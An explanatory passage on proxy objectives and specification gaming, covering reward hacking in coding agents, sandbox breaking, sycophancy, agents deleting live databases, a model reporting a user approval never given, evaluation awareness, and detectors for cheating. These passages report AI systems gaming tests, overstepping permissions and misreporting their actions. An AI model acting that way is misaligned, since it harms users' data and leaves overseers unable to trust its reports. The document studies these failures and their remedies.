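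The trial has produced better evidence about its effects than the VA cancellations did, partly because CMS chose states that researchers could compare with others. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country, using two years of records from before the launch and six months from after it. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the other states, and the other reviewed services fell by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that did not need approval did not change significantly, which supports the view that the new requirement caused the fall.

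Those figures measure how much treatment stopped, not how much waste stopped. Suppose doctors in one state gave 1,000 injections a month, of which 300 did no good. A 15 per cent fall removes 150. If all 150 come from the useless 300, the programme has halved the waste without depriving anyone of needed treatment. If the fall affects useful and useless injections in equal proportion, 105 people a month go without an injection that would have helped them. Medicare's bill for injections falls by the same amount in both cases. Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

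## AI models and agents that optimise the wrong thing

The model that sorted the VA's contracts followed a badly written instruction. A developer can also train the wrong objective into a model before any user gives it an instruction.

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system tries different actions, a *reward function* scores them, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The reward function is a proxy for what the developer wants. Training responds only to the score, so anything the developer wanted but didn't score is an omitted good.

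OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave an early example from Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent earned its reward by hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle and keep hitting the same blocks. Suppose the full course passes 30 blocks and takes two minutes, while a small circle passes 3 blocks that reappear every five seconds. In two minutes, the circling boat would hit 72 blocks, compared with 30 for a boat that finished the course.

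The blocks were a *shaping reward*, a reward given for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) explains that shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In the simplest potential-based version, each position on the course has a value, and the reward for each move is the change in value. The boat gains points by moving towards the finish and loses the same number by moving back, so a full circle earns nothing.

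### Coding models that earn rewards for passing tests

Progress is harder to measure in programming than on a race course. Developers often train coding models on real faults from public software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and a copy of the project from before anyone fixed it, and earns a reward if its changes pass a set of hidden tests. This saves work because nobody has to read the code, but tests cover only part of what a correct repair must do. A program meant to sort lists could pass three tests by storing the three expected answers, and still be unable to sort any other list.

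*EvilGenie* (2025) tested coding agents from three companies and found reward hacking in all of them, even on clearly specified problems, though it was far more common on ambiguous ones. The study also found that rates had fallen over time among reasoning models from Anthropic, which develops Claude.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. The share of attempts that used a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A comparison involving R1-Zero suggests that reinforcement learning caused much of the difference, since the rate was 0.6 per cent without it and 13.9 per cent with it. Simple changes to the test environment removed nearly 88 per cent of the shortcuts without reducing the number of tasks models completed. However, some models that almost never took shortcuts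 on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

Difficulty mattered in a later experiment too. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, chose 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system, and ran each model three times on each task. Gui cut off the network and removed every copy of the real fix, so a search for the answer could not succeed. Nearly every model searched anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Such searches were rare on easy problems. Some of the behaviour Gui counted as searches, such as listing the machine's installed software, could have had innocent reasons.

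Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. The experiment observed only finished models, so it cannot confirm that explanation, but Anthropic has found the same process in its own training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, describes tasks in which the model had to operate a computer through its screen. A few began at a login page but did not supply the login details, so training rewarded the model for guessing them.

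Anthropic then tried its models on tasks that had the same obstacle but had not been part of training. All of them guessed at login details in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 did something more serious in about 20 per cent of attempts. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or left an easy opportunity for it. Anthropic removed those environments from future training until it could improve them. It had checked them earlier, but with less capable models that missed some of the hacks the flawed rewards already allowed.

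Anthropic also measured how often cheating earned a reward during training. On a large family of coding tasks, the rate was between 0.12 and 0.44 per cent of episodes for earlier models and about 0.06 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Attempts were much more common, and an automated judge flagged them in roughly 20 to 28 per cent of episodes on a set of tasks that recent models shared. Even at 0.06 per cent, a million episodes would include about 600 in which training reinforced cheating.

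Finished models' test results have improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened closed-off computer environment (a *sandbox*), and most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. In a similar test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

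These falls may overstate the improvement in ordinary use, because models increasingly recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a separate audit in which Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic expects reward hacking in training to become harder to reduce as models advance.

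### Approval as a reward

Developers can't score a conversation with tests, so they also rely on what people like. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and restored an earlier version.

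In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model gave supportive but insincere answers.

Suppose users show a chatbot weak business plans. If 70 per cent approve of praise and 50 per cent approve of honest criticism, a reward based on approval will favour praise. The order might reverse if the same users were asked a year later, after some had lost their savings. The outcome of the advice is an omitted good when the score depends on users' first reactions. Approval also becomes a corrupted measure, because the model can raise it without giving more useful answers.

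OpenAI's account is an explanation of a product failure, not a report of a controlled experiment, so it can't establish how much of the change came from short-term feedback. The mechanism OpenAI describes is still plausible, and Gao and colleagues' curves showed that reward models trained on people's preferences fail under strong optimisation.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from flattery. It also said that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Users could see the problem, and OpenAI acted within days. A model that gave reassuring but slightly worse advice, without obvious flattery, might have stayed in use for much longer.

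### Penalties for long reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Every *token*, a word or part of a word, takes computing time, and models often use thousands of them on easy questions. Developers therefore add a penalty for length to the reward to reduce this waste.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) writes the simplest version as

reward = Acc(*L*) − *λL*

where *L* is the number of tokens, Acc(*L*) is the accuracy at that length and *λ* is the penalty per token. The reward is highest at the length where one more token adds exactly *λ* to accuracy. If accuracy is still rising at that point, the model learns to stop too early.

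A fixed penalty per token reduces accuracy most on hard problems. Suppose that accuracy after *L* tokens is 1 − e^(−*L*/*k*), with a larger *k* for harder problems. One more token then adds e^(−*L*/*k*)/*k* to accuracy. The model does best to stop when this gain equals the penalty per token, *λ*, which gives an accuracy of 1 − *kλ*. With a penalty of one percentage point per 100 tokens, *λ* is 0.0001.

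Later methods reduce the penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by *s*^*γ*, where *s* is the share of attempts that solve the problem and *γ* is a constant. It applies the penalty only to answers close to the maximum length, but the same scaling works in the simpler example. If *γ* is 1 and the penalty per token is *λs*, training settles where 1 − *s* = *kλs*, so accuracy is 1/(1 + *kλ*).

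| Problem | Tokens, fixed penalty | Accuracy, fixed penalty | Tokens, scaled penalty | Accuracy, scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*k* = 500) | 1,500 | 95% | 1,520 | 95% |
| Hard (*k* = 4,000) | 3,670 | 60% | 5,010 | 71% |
| Very hard (*k* = 10,000) | 0 | 0% | 6,930 | 50% |

Under the fixed penalty, the model uses no tokens on the very hard problem, because the penalty for even the first token is as large as the gain from it. The reward included accuracy, so the error is in how it weighted accuracy against length. A developer who looked mainly at easy questions would see a large drop in token use and hardly any loss of accuracy.

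Training can also remove some of a real model's reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a model with 7 billion parameters could still answer simple mathematics problems after training cut its reasoning by 90 per cent. Judged by accuracy alone, most of that reasoning was waste. But the study also found that accuracy collapsed once answers became too short for the model's ability.

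*DLER* (2025) disputes that length penalties themselves cause the usual loss of accuracy. It used the crudest penalty, which gives no reward to any answer over a fixed length, and attributed the earlier losses to poor training techniques. Better techniques shortened reasoning by up to 70 per cent without reducing accuracy. However, it also found that training proprietary models on small academic datasets often made them less accurate, and that length penalties made this worse. A further correction recovered all the lost accuracy, and the models still used 47 per cent fewer tokens.

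Many of the newer methods protect difficult problems in some way, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) describes one that measured how often a model solved each problem during training and penalised extra tokens more heavily on problems it usually got right. Compared with uniform penalties, this moved tokens from easy problems to hard ones and raised accuracy on the hardest.

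People can check how a model reached an answer by reading its reasoning, but these formulas score only accuracy and length, so the model gets no credit for being readable. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* describes visible reasoning disappearing after training. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 found that the model's reasoning was denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier models. Anthropic did not attribute this to a length penalty, and other parts of training could have caused it. Mythos 5.1 was more legible than Mythos 5, though slightly less so than Claude Opus 5.

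### Agents that delete things still in use

An *agent* is a model that can act as well as write, for example by running commands on a computer. When someone asks an agent to tidy up, it can delete things by mistake as quickly as the computer allows.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how the developer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website in early 2026. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that can build or dismantle whole sets of servers and databases. He forgot to upload the file that recorded what already existed, so the agent built duplicates. He stopped it, asked it to identify the duplicates and then uploaded the missing file, expecting the agent to finish removing them before it used the file.

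Instead, Claude followed the file and dismantled everything listed there, including a second, live website. This deleted a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the sites, helped restore the data within about a day. Claude had earlier advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but Grigorev had not wanted the cost and trouble of keeping two setups.

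In April an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which were on the same storage volume. The agent had been working in a test environment and tried to fix a problem with login details by deleting a volume. The newest surviving backup was three months old, so staff had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

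When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This confession is weak evidence on its own, because a model can write a plausible explanation without access to the real cause of its behaviour, but it does fit the order of events. Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems, which let a single command delete the data and its backups without asking for confirmation.

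In a more recent case, an AI coding agent deleted 48,000 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to links that make a folder appear in more than one place. Deleting the contents of what looks like a spare copy may therefore delete the originals.

Individual incidents don't show how often this happens, so developers test for it. To test Mythos 5, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without proper permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It stopped each session just before the damage, let different models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment, and had another model judge the results.

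Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and both were more likely to than Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to affect more people's work, for example by changing a shared database instead of a local copy. Anthropic flagged only 1 to 2 per cent of sessions overall.

The rates in this kind of test can be much higher because each trial begins at a point where a model has already gone wrong. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives rates of 18 to 25 per cent for that model and 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, but Mythos 5 brought no further improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing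 and office settings.

### Does understanding language solve the problem?

A current language model can easily explain why an office might need a spare server. The boat-racing agent had only a score to work from, while today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rewards them. thezvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that early testimonials for the newest Claude models praised how well they understand users' intent. Testimonials are weak evidence, but the falling rates of reward hacking support them. Perhaps models no longer read an order to cut waste too literally.

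This objection is most convincing when a user's instructions leave out something the user cares about. A better model than VA's might not have flagged the internet contracts, or might have replied with a question about what the prompt meant. But a better understanding of language would not settle a dispute about which programmes a government should pay for.

Training errors are different, because the reward can favour behaviour that the model can recognise as unwanted. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 per cent of the episodes with reward hacking included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often one that presented the shortcut as legitimate. Anthropic's analysis of the internal workings of Mythos 5 indicated that the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

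*Reward Hacking*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test that separates understanding from behaviour more directly. When researchers gave the model coding problems that had no honest solution, it cheated on 37.5 per cent of them, and on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The model evidently understood the instruction, since its cheating fell by nearly half, but it did not always obey. Earlier models had done worse.

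Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. Its instructions were to maximise profit relative to its competitors, with a warning that only the most profitable agents would avoid being shut down. The system card reports that the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but fixed prices anyway. It also reasoned that nothing it did in the simulation could cause real harm, so the result may not carry over to a real business. The model refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure, so the profit target did not override everything else.

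During real work at Anthropic, an experiment needed computing capacity that could be freed by deleting another job. Fable 5.1 had the information that the deletion required the user's explicit approval, but it reported an approval that the user had never given. Anthropic found this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model outputs it monitored.

A model can understand a request and follow it faithfully but still make mistakes because it lacks knowledge. Grigorev and Claude could have agreed on the meaning of "duplicate" and still lost the database, because the agent lacked the context to know what the second website meant to him. In the PocketOS case, the agent didn't know that deleting one volume would destroy live data, and it could not have learned this from reading about human values.

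Small gaps in knowledge add up when an agent works through a long list. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time when it judges that a file is unused, and its mistakes are independent. If it deletes 100 files, the chance that it has removed nothing in use is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is about 90 per cent for 100 files and 37 per cent for 1,000. To do better, the agent needs to check a reliable record of which programs use which files before it deletes anything.

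## How specification errors are found

People usually find a specification error by comparing the proxy with other evidence about the true objective. An agent can check which programs use a file before deleting it, but most of what an objective leaves out has no similar record of what depends on it. One well-documented error found this way was in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

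### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The extra care included dedicated nurses and more appointments for patients with complex needs. Places were expensive, so health systems ranked patients by a score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assessed about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need.

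Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had the patients' scores, bills, diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

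The algorithm's mistake was to use cost as a stand-in for need. An audit of its predictions would have missed this, because Black and White patients with equal scores went on to cost about the same. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. Untreated illness produces no bill, so people who had trouble getting care looked healthier than they were.

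To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those the algorithm selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors also reviewed many patients before enrolment, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the sickest among them would have given 26.9 per cent.

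The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict. They compared the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
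| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the patient data and training method unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

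A federal rule covering such tools (Federal Register, 2024) bars certain health organisations from discriminating by race through "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. In June 2026 the federal health department, HHS, announced it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against racial discrimination after a court struck out the provisions on gender identity.

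Developers still use cost as a standard of success. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a study that rated an AI model above a conventional one because it identified 41 per cent of the highest future spenders, compared with 29 per cent. That is an improvement in forecasting spending, but it does not show that the model finds more of the people who need help. Some tools use a label closer to health. One of the models in the Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026), written for Maryland, predicts hospital admissions that earlier care might have prevented, though this label still misses sick people who never reach a hospital.

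A model's inputs can matter as well as its label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of risk factors in the 2019 case. Distance from a clinic is a possible example. If people who live far away get less care, adding distance to a model makes its cost predictions more accurate, but it lowers those people's scores even when they are just as ill as people nearby.

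### A measure that nobody is optimising

Obermeyer and colleagues found the error because they had a measure of health that the algorithm had not been trained to predict. Koretz found a similar error in a school district by giving students the old mathematics test after scores on the new test had recovered.

An independent measure works best if its mistakes differ from the proxy's. Counting diagnosed illnesses is not ideal, because someone who never sees a doctor gets no diagnosis. The researchers therefore also compared test results, and found that at equal scores Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Those results still left out people who had never been tested.

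Researchers have also tried to reduce the data needed to find a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a method that compares how easily a model can learn each label for different groups of patients. The test used the same kind of data, with 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available. The study reports that this was enough to identify the least biased of three labels, though someone first had to include chronic illness among them.

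An independent check can be small, because it only has to reveal a large discrepancy. A random survey of 400 people usually estimates a percentage to within about 5 points, so one would easily have exposed the 19-point gap between the official A&E figures in England and patients' reports.

The check also must not become part of the target. A manager who keeps adjusting a programme until the survey results improve is optimising the survey too, and needs another measure to find out whether patients are better off.

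One comparison at the start is rarely enough, because a proxy and the true objective often improve together at first, as they did in the clinic with four services. Checking both at intervals can show the proxy still rising after the independent measure has levelled off. The checks also have to cover a long enough period. From a yearly survey of wood yields, the German foresters would have concluded that their first spruces were a success.

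### Checking what a tool removed

Auditors of a savings drive should sample what it removed as well as what it kept. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 contracts, 50 of them useless, and a tool flags 90 per cent of the useless ones and 10 per cent of the useful ones. It flags 45 useless contracts and 95 useful ones, so most of the contracts it flags are useful.

| | Useless | Useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
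| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 900 of the 1,000 contracts, but 95 of the 140 it flags as useless, or 68 per cent, are useful. Useful contracts outnumber useless ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 10 per cent of the useful ones produces more mistakes than correct flags. To reduce the share of flagged contracts that are useful to 10 per cent, the tool could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 useful contracts, about one in 200.

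An auditor who looks only at the 860 contracts the tool did not flag will find a few useless ones and may conclude that the tool should be more aggressive. This can lead to a prompt like the VA tool's, in which every correction concerned a contract the model had failed to flag. An auditor who reads five flagged contracts chosen at random will almost certainly find the real problem, because the chance that all five are useless is about 0.3 per cent. A small sample is much less likely to include a rare disaster. If one of the 140 flagged contracts is critical, a random sample of 20 will include it only one time in seven.

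The results get worse if the organisation repeats the exercise. After it cancels all 140 contracts, only 5 of the remaining 860 are useless. A second tool that is equally accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to the first tool's, would flag about 90 of the 860, and about 95 per cent of those flagged would be useful.

The savings total does not show how many of the cancelled contracts were useful. If each contract costs £10,000 a year, cancelling the first 140 saves £1.4 million a year, of which only £450,000 was going to useless contracts. The organisation would report the same £1.4 million if all 140 had been useful.

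Complaints can miss specification errors, because people can complain only if they notice a loss and know what caused it. A patient with a low score from the cost algorithm might never have heard of the programme. Someone whom cancelled research would have helped in ten years has nothing to complain about yet. Those who complain at once may include a supplier who was paid for doing nothing, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the harm.

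### Switching something off to see who objects

A manager can sometimes get complaints sooner by removing something temporarily. Computer administrators call this a *scream test*. They disconnect a server that seems unused, but keep it intact and reconnect it if anyone objects. The test takes little effort and can reveal users who don't appear in any record. It would also work for many of the files that an AI agent might otherwise delete.

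A trial removal has to last long enough for somebody to need what is missing. A thirty-day trial will reveal the need for a program that runs the monthly payroll, but it has only about an 8 per cent chance of including the day when another program prepares the annual accounts.

Removing the spare server from the director's office for a one-month trial would be nearly useless. The main server has a one-in-twenty chance of failing in any year, so the chance that it fails during the trial is about 0.4 per cent. The director would learn more by switching off the main server on a quiet Sunday, with engineers standing by, and seeing what the office can still do.

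Trial removal also fails when the people affected cannot object, as with unconscious patients, young children and people not yet born. Someone then has to measure the effects on them, preferably by withdrawing the service in a few randomly chosen places and comparing those places with the rest.

Some removals are also hard to reverse, because staff who lose their jobs may not come back. A trial can itself do serious harm, for example if a hospital turns off a ventilator alarm to find out what it is for.

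### Why testing cannot prove a proxy safe

All these methods look for particular failures. Ideally, someone could prove in advance that a proxy is safe however hard a system optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates when this is possible.

They compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Let *J*₁(*π*) be the expected true reward of a policy *π*, and *J*₂(*π*) its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* if the available policies include some *π* and *π*′ for which

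*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′)

and *unhackable* if they do not. A single pair that the proxy ranks the wrong way round is therefore enough to make it hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable. A better plan and a worse one sometimes get the same score, but the worse one never scores higher. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

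The safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can also choose how likely it is to clean each room. If it cleans only the attic, the proxy reward and the true reward are both 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, the proxy reward is 0.9 and the true reward is 1.9, so the worse plan scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies in exactly the same order. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The reward for each step must depend only on that step, and a policy's choice only on the current state. The set of policies must also contain an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every small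 adjustment to that policy's probabilities.

The proof relies on the geometry that Karwowski and colleagues later used, in which each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction. Unless two reward functions have the same direction, some small step from one policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other, and an open set always has room for that step. Restricting the policies to those that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem, because they also contain an open set.

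A finite set of policies may have no unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that such a proxy always exists, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise in one direction, rise in the other or stay constant, so every proxy is equivalent to the true reward, hackable or constant.

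The 2026 paper also considers a system that has the right reward but an imperfect model of how the world works. It proves that, in large sets of policies, such a system will nearly always rank some pair in the wrong order. One example is an agent that is rewarded for keeping every useful file but is wrong about which programs use them.

These results make it very hard to certify a target. Testing a proxy on a hundred past decisions can show that it ranked those correctly, but not that it will rank every new option correctly. However, a hackable proxy may never cause harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable even if it disagrees with the true goal only about policies that a system would probably never find. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy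 would undervalue that discovery.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more loosely, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the way people already drive. Optimising such a proxy counts as reward hacking only if it yields less true reward than the base policy. When the clinic measured three of its four services, its true value rose from 16 to 17.3, so this would not count as hacking even though the clinic closed the fourth service.

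Designers can sometimes guarantee this weaker kind of safety. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its repair method produces a reward function that is not hackable in the looser sense.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested how often imperfect proxies cause harm. The researchers trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger models, and separately measured the true reward, which fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

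In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models merged into the traffic and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped on the slip road and never merged. For example, 20 cars might all travel at 50 km/h after a merge. If one stops so that the other 19 can travel at 60, the average rises to 57, even though the person in the stopped car never arrives.

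The COVID-19 proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both infections and average restrictions low but might have caused public unrest.

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in every environment except one of the traffic simulations, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have exposed most of these failures. Testing small models first would not have been enough either, because the harmful behaviour appeared only above a certain size. A developer who tests a new model only where its predecessor failed could likewise miss failures that first appear in the new model.

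Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one, without measuring the true reward. They scored the detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. One detector scored 0.89 on a traffic task but only 0.45 on the COVID-19 task, and every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task.

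### Language models as detectors

Language models can now read a transcript of another model's work and judge whether it cheated. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined material from eleven public datasets. It tested six models as detectors, without extra training, on about 5,000 examples from six of those datasets. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of honest responses. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35.3 per cent.

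The four strongest detectors with complete results recognised nearly every case in which a model had rewritten the code that scored it. They did worse on two datasets of long tasks in which models used tools, which is the kind of work agents mostly do in real use. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower there than on the other datasets, and the share of cheating they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in several other ways, so tool use may not be the whole reason.

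Changing what a detector reads can improve or worsen its performance. When Quan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from transcripts, one small model's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849, but a larger model's fell from 0.977 to 0.950. Training on some datasets improved detectors' average performance on five of six unseen datasets. A developer therefore needs to test a detector on the transcripts it will monitor.

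The screening arithmetic applies here too, because cheating may be much rarer in ordinary use than in a benchmark. Suppose one in 1,000 transcripts contains cheating, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 3.5 per cent of honest transcripts. In a million transcripts, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 35,000. The detector could still be worthwhile, since people would read about 36,000 transcripts instead of a million. Its mistakes would do much less harm than those in a savings drive, as long as a flag leads only to someone reading the transcript.

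Developers might also use a detector as part of the training reward. Pan and colleagues warn that an agent would then optimise against the detector, so the detector would have to withstand attempts to fool it. A model that learned to hide its cheating would also score well.

A transcript often can't show that a specification left out something valuable. The detectors in *RH-Detect* could infer a task's purpose only from the transcript. To identify why the VA's model should not have flagged the internet contracts, a detector would have needed information about what happens in a hospital when the internet stops working.

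## How unmeasured goods can be protected

Testing can't prove that a target is safe, so anyone who sets one also needs ways to limit the harm if it is incomplete. Managers have long used some of these remedies, while AI researchers have tried others only in small simulations. All of them reduce the savings, and they differ in how much the person setting the target has to know.

### More measures and minimum levels

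The simplest remedy is to add the missing good to the target, or to set a *floor*, a level below which nobody may cut it. In the clinic with four services, the manager closed home visits and support for carers because the target counted only consultations and vaccinations. Suppose the health authority forbids the manager to cut either unmeasured service below level 4. The manager cuts both to 4, because the target gives no reason to provide more, and raises the measured services to about 5.8. The true value is then 19.7, compared with 14.1 without the floors and 16 at the start.

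The authority doesn't need to know the best level, since any floor between 3 and 6 gives a true value of at least 18.8. But a floor of 7, the clinic's current level for both services, prevents any improvement because it leaves no capacity to move. Staff who want to protect an existing budget have a reason to ask for that floor.

Floors protect only the goods that somebody has thought of. If the authority remembers home visits but forgets support for carers, the manager closes that service and the true value is 17.0. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, say that constraints work well when designers know exactly what a system must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general safeguard. *Correlated Proxies* makes the related objection that constraints move the difficulty from writing the objective to writing the constraints.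 People can also game a floor, as English hospitals did by calling hallway trolleys "beds".

### Penalties for side effects

A *side effect* is a change to the world that the objective neither asked for nor penalised. AI researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects, which would protect goods that nobody has listed. The system receives

reward − *β* × (distance between the present state and a baseline state)

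where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to choose the baseline and a way to measure distance from it.

A penalty that simply counts what has changed can work badly. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested one on a simulated robot in a room with a moving toy train (*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, 2019). The robot broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place.

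*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts lost possibilities instead. Let *R*(*a*, *x*) be how easily the system can get from state *a* to state *x*, from 0 for impossible to 1. The distance is then the average over all states *x* of

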